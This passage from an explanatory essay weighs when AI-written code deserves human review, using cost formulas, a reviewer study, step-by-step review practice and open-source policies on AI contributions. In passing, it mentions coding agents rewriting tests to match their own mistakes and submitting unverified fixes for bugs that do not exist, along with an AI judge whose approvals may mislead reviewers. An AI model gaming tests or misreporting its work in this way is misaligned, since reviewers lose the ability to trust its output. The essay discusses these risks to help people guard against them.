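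H = C ÷ (p × d) = $100 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = $4,000

So reading code only to find defects is worth the cost if a defect would do more than $4,000 of harm. If automatic checks cut the chance of a defect to 1%, the threshold rises to $20,000.

That second figure assumes the reader still catches half of what remains, which may be wrong. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, people caught half of all the bugs but only about 36% of those that Claude Opus 5 missed. But readers may catch more than half if the checks remove mechanical faults that people rarely notice.

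Learning can lower the first threshold a lot. Suppose the reader has a one in five chance of later having to repair this code in a hurry, and having read it would then save $300. L is then $60, and the threshold falls from $4,000 to $1,600.

H should be an average that includes rare disasters. If 99 defects in 100 cost $500 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $10,500, so reading the code is worth the cost even though the typical defect is cheap. H should also include the cost of bad design, which makes each later change to the code a little more expensive.

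### Which of these can a team measure?

Reading time is the easiest to measure, since a team can record it. The team can estimate p from the share of past changes that later needed a fix, a revert or an emergency repair. Published figures are a poor substitute. Several writers cite CodeRabbit's finding that AI-coauthored pull requests had about 1.7 times as many issues as human ones, but those issues include poor readability as well as defects.

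A team can estimate d by counting defects as Fagan did. If reviewers caught 12 defects and another 18 turned up in use, the estimate is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. The team should also read a random sample of the changes it normally skips, because otherwise it won't notice if they become riskier.

Past incidents give some idea of H, but a young product may not have had its worst one yet. L is mostly a guess. An article published by O'Reilly suggests some warning signs of too little understanding, such as a team needing more than half an hour in an incident review to grasp what happened. These signs can show that a team has read too little, but not what one more read would be worth.

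### What one team's reviewers caught

Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, used agents to measure how an open-source team reviewed its code. The agents collected 4,176 review comments and summaries by twelve reviewers and turned the recurring points into 57 checks. They then applied the checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests, using the version that the first reviewer saw. More than half failed at least one check, with about 700 issues in total:

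| Kind of issue | Raised by people or bots | Raised by people |
|---|---|---|
| Needs judgement, such as concurrency | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Could be found by a script | 10% | 5% |

Individual reviewers raised between 0% and 38% of the issues in the changes they reviewed, with a median of about 20%. With d at 20% in the first example above, reading would be worth its cost only if the harm exceeded $10,000.

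This supports building a gate that every change must pass before a person looks at it. Scripts would handle the mechanical issues, and readers would focus on the issues they are better at noticing. But the percentages are rough, because agents simulated the scripts instead of running them and could see the review comments, which Cate thinks made the judgement figures look better than they should.

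The gate might also prevent few bugs. Agents traced 345 of the issues reviewers missed, and a later fix touched the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected for other new code in the same pull requests. Many of the missed issues may not have mattered, although the follow-up lasted six weeks at most and would miss most of the harm from poor design.

A team also has to agree on the rules before it automates them. Every reviewer in the study flagged leftover dead code, but only half ever raised the most common architecture rule. The agents set aside another 16 norms because authors had objected to them, sometimes for good reasons.

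### Four kinds of change

Few teams will calculate the benefit of reading every pull request. They can instead sort changes by four properties that affect it:

- *Harm.* A fault in the payment code costs more than one in an internal report.
- *Reversibility.* A team can undo a bad page layout in minutes, but rolling back the code doesn't restore deleted customer records.
- *Novelty of the design.* A new structure is more likely to be wrong than another copy of an established one, and the reader learns more from it.
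- *Lifetime.* Bad structure costs little in code that the team will delete next week.

*Agentic Code Review* uses a similar list but replaces reversibility and novelty with the number of people who must understand the code. O'Reilly's article recommends a full review if a change directly controls access, money or data integrity, if a bug could cause more than 15 minutes of downtime, or if the team can roll the change back without manual work. The third condition must be the wrong way round, because a change that is easy to undo needs less review.

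In *Should humans still review all your code?*, Holkeri (2026) also asks whether the team is comfortable not fully understanding that part of the code. Holkeri cites a Carnegie Mellon study of 807 repositories in which adopting Cursor, a coding tool, raised code complexity by about 41%. A team that lets complexity build up is betting that future models will be able to untangle it. That bet is much safer for a prototype than for a system the team expects to keep for ten years.

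Here is the rule applied to four changes, again with invented numbers:

| Change | p | d | H | p × d × H | L | C | Read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway prototype | 20% | 50% | $100 | $10 | $0 | $100 | No |
| Routine dependency update | 2% | 10% | $10,000 | $20 | $0 | $100 | No |
| Change to a shared interface | 5% | 50% | $3,000 | $75 | $60 | $100 | Yes |
| Change to payments or login | 1% | 50% | $200,000 | $1,000 | $100 | $300 | Yes |

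*The prototype* is the least worth reading, although it is the most likely to contain a defect. That would still be so if a defect did five times as much harm. Reading the code would become more worthwhile if the prototype handled real customer data or people started relying on it. Osmani warns that teams rarely notice when a project reaches that point, and that they keep their old habits for a few months too long.

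A dependency update may change only a version number. The code that changed is inside the library, so running the tests is a better use of time than reading the diff. Someone should look more closely if the new version changes how the library behaves, or if the library handles logins or encryption.

*The shared interface* is the closest case. Suppose an agent adds a severity level to `warn`, which is called in fifty places. The expected saving from catching defects is only $75, so the decision depends on the $60 value of learning, which is a guess. A team that doubts that figure could have someone read only the ten lines that define the new interface. That might cost $20 and would cover most of the decisions that other code will depend on.

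*Payments and login* deserve a careful read even though strong checks have made defects rare. A second reader may also be worth the cost. If the first reader catches half of the defects, 0.5% of changes still contain a defect. A second reader who catches half of the remaining defects saves another $500 per change on average, and their time costs $300. The saving is smaller if both readers tend to miss the same defects.

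Some teams also have to satisfy auditors. Holkeri points out that SOC 2 Type 2, a common security audit, requires companies to control, test and approve their changes but doesn't prescribe how. Automated checks can therefore satisfy it if the company deliberately chooses and documents them.

### A review, step by step

When a change is worth a person's time, much of the work can happen before anyone opens the diff:

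| Step | What it can catch | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the plan and design constraints before the agent writes code | Work on the wrong problem, or in the wrong part of the program | Practitioners' judgement |
| 2. Limit the size of the change | Little by itself, but it makes the later steps easier | Studies of human review, which show a correlation |
| 3. Require evidence that the change works | Code that nobody has run, and fixes for bugs that don't exist | Practitioners' judgement |
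| 4. Read the interfaces and data formats first | Decisions that will be hard to undo | Design principles, with no direct test |
| 5. Check that the tests would fail without the change | Tests that would pass whatever the code did | The result of running the tests |
| 6. Read the risky parts of the diff | Faulty logic, missing cases and broken constraints | Evidence that people catch some bugs agents miss, but only judgement about which parts are risky |

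**The plan.** For the request to silence servers under repair, a plan might read: "Hold warnings during a repair, as we do during backups. When the repair ends, report any problem that remains." Someone who knows the program can check this in a minute. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who merges about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading them. Chen writes detailed plans and runs every change through an automatic gate. But he works alone on new software, so his example is weak evidence of what would work for a team with an old codebase.

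**Size.** Czerwonka and colleagues found that reviewers' comments are less useful on very large changes. Agents will divide their work if asked. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing it into *chunks*, each the smallest set of edits that can be merged together without breaking the build or the tests. If an agent adds a severity level to `warn` and tidies the backup code, those are two chunks, and a reviewer can accept one and reject the other.

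**Evidence.** Osmani would refuse to review a pull request unless it came with a statement of its purpose, a diff of readable size, the test output and proof that someone had run the code. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* also requires an assistant that finds a non-trivial bug to try to reproduce it, because many of the unverified reports that reach maintainers are invalid.

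**Interfaces and data formats.** The reviewer can ask whether severity should be a number or a name before reading the code that handles it. The format will be hard to change once operators' scripts depend on it. If the interface is wrong, the reviewer can send the change back without reading the rest.

**Tests.** Holkeri recommends having the agent undo its implementation and confirm that a test fails, and FrontierCode's graders run a similar check. The repair request shows both its value and its limits. Suppose the program already records which servers are under repair, and the agent only has to change `warn`. It writes two tests:

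```python
def test_silent_during_repair():
    start_repair("db1")
    warn("disk nearly full", server="db1")
    assert printed() == []

def test_reported_after_repair():
    start_repair("db1")
    warn("disk nearly full", server="db1")
    end_repair("db1")        # the disk is still full
    assert printed() == ["db1: disk nearly full"]
```

| Version of `warn` | Silent during repair | Reported after repair |
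|---|---|---|
| Old code | Fails | Passes |
| Early `return` | Passes | Fails |
| Extended hold | Passes | Passes |

The first test fails on the old code, so it detects the new behaviour. The second passes on the old code, which prints the warning straight away. A team that threw out every test that passes without the change would lose the only one that exposes the early `return`. It makes more sense to require that at least one test fails on the old code.

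Osmani also recommends *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in the code and reports any that no test detects. If the tool deleted the line that stores held messages, the second test would fail, showing that it can catch that error. Osmani advises reading changes to existing tests before reading the code, in case the agent rewrote a test to match its mistake.

A team could have people review the riskiest parts of a change. Participants in Heander and colleagues' study proposed ranking lines by how rarely people had changed them, because they thought stable code was more dangerous to touch. This seems reasonable for edits to old code, but it wouldn't work for a new file, which has no history. Osmani cites a more specific list from GitHub, which includes removed tests, lowered coverage requirements, duplicates of existing helper functions, and unchecked user text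 that reaches a language model.

Spinellis notes that people who receive automated recommendations are less likely to notice problems the automation missed. A reviewer might therefore do better to read the risky code before opening an agent's findings, although none of these writers has tested that order.

### Comparing the published advice

JetBrains, which makes programming tools and a coding agent called Junie, based *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) on Heander and colleagues' study. According to the framework, the central problem is that a model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. A reviewer who knows a colleague's weak spots can concentrate on them, but any line from an agent could be wrong, so the reviewer tries to read them all. JetBrains uses the term *trust calibration* for the ability to match effort to the risk of each part of the code.

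The framework has three levels. The first gives the reviewer an overview of the change, with diagrams and an explanation of the agent's reasoning. At the second level, the tool ranks files and lines by risk, and another model acts as a "judge", marking possible problems with traffic lights. At the third, the reviewer goes through the change chunk by chunk, with each chunk linked to the relevant part of the prompt.

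The evidence for it is thin. Heander and colleagues worked with 17 practitioners, seven of whom returned to help design the tool. They then ran a survey and kept 43 of the 97 responses, discarding 54 that appeared to come from language models. Of the 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall effort, but they had only watched an animated demonstration with prewritten AI assessments, and 35% had taken part in the earlier workshops. Nobody has measured whether reviewers who use the tool catch more defects. The judge is also a language model, so its green lights could mislead people in the same way the code does.

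JetBrains mainly wants to help a reviewer who has already opened a change find the parts most likely to be wrong. Osmani's advice in June focused more on choosing which changes deserve that attention, based on how much damage a fault would do. A team needs both, because the expected damage is the probability of a fault (p) multiplied by the harm it would cause (H). A doubtful line in a throwaway script can wait, and so can a change to the payment code that only corrects a comment.

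They also differ over how much to rely on existing tools. Osmani already has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests by risk, then spends a few minutes on those that look safe and reads the risky ones carefully. This makes a large queue manageable, but it depends on the agent identifying the risky changes, so the random sample described earlier should include changes that the agent rated safe.

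Brasil (2026), in *When I reject AI code even if it works*, starts from the reviewer's own understanding. Brasil rejects working code when:

- Brasil can't explain the approach in their own words
- the diff is bigger than the problem
- the code introduces abstractions before anyone has shown a need for them
- the change makes the system harder to reason about
- Brasil is trusting the output more than their own understanding

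Two of the five describe the reader and could apply to good code. They make sense if the reader has to maintain the code or answer for it, but make much less sense for a script that will run once. The other three are about design, and a reviewer can apply them without new tools.

Brasil often throws away an agent's whole first attempt. The second goes better because Brasil understands the problem by then, although large tasks still take days. This is one developer's experience, but it suggests that a team could use a first attempt it never intends to merge as a low-effort way to learn about the problem. It also suggests that agreeing on a plan isn't always enough, since Brasil plans first and still feels overloaded when reviewing code they haven't thought through.

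Brasil wants human review to remain mandatory alongside AI review, which is stricter than Osmani's advice. O'Reilly's article reserves line-by-line reading for critical changes and suggests that engineers pass a short quiz on such changes before submitting them. It estimates that the quiz and its other learning exercises add about an hour to a critical pull request, but calls its time estimates illustrative.

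### What open-source projects require

Open-source maintainers can't choose their contributors or give them time to check their work, so several large projects have made whoever submits AI-written code responsible for reading it first.

The Linux kernel forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A person has to add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. Contributors should also disclose which tools they used, what prompts they gave and how they tested the result, according to the kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. They must be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject a series of patches without detailed review.

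The kernel's disclosure rules have changed quickly. Contributors once had to name the model in an "Assisted-by" tag. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened this to "LLM" in July because naming models gave their makers free advertising. In October, developers proposed dropping the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of 18,533 recent commits had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. By November, developers had removed the request for it from the kernel's documentation.

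A tag like this helps maintainers only if most people who use AI include it. Otherwise, an untagged patch is no safer than a tagged one, and the honest contributors get the extra scrutiny. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that without tags, nobody will be able to tell whether AI-written code caused a later fault. That is a real loss, but the record was already poor, with tags on 10% of commits. Maintainers still want to know how a patch was produced, and the discussion favoured putting this in the covering message instead of the permanent history.

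Individual maintainers can be stricter. Linux Magazine (2026) reports that the kernel's staging area, which holds code not yet up to the kernel's usual standard, now rejects AI-generated patches. Many newcomers start there with simple clean-ups, so what they learn may matter more than the patches themselves.

LLVM, which develops compilers and related tools, lets contributors use any tool, but they must read everything a model generates before asking anyone else to review it, and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM advises newcomers to begin with small contributions they can fully understand. It adopted the policy after nuisance contributions increased during 2025, according to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

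Debian, which produces a widely used version of Linux, held a vote of its developers on AI-assisted contributions in August 2026. The ballot in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) had eight proposals, including a ban, and a "none of the above" option. "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won. The adopted text, quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, requires members to take care over the origin and licensing of what they contribute and to meet the existing standards whatever tools they use. Voters preferred allowing AI-assisted contributions with conditions to banning them by 273 to 111, according to the count published by Debian (2026).

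These rules move much of the work of reading code from the maintainer to the submitter, who is usually in a better position to know what the change is for. But a maintainer can't easily check that the submitter read the code. Asking the submitter questions helps, which is an assumption behind LLVM's policy, but the submitter can paste back an agent's answers.
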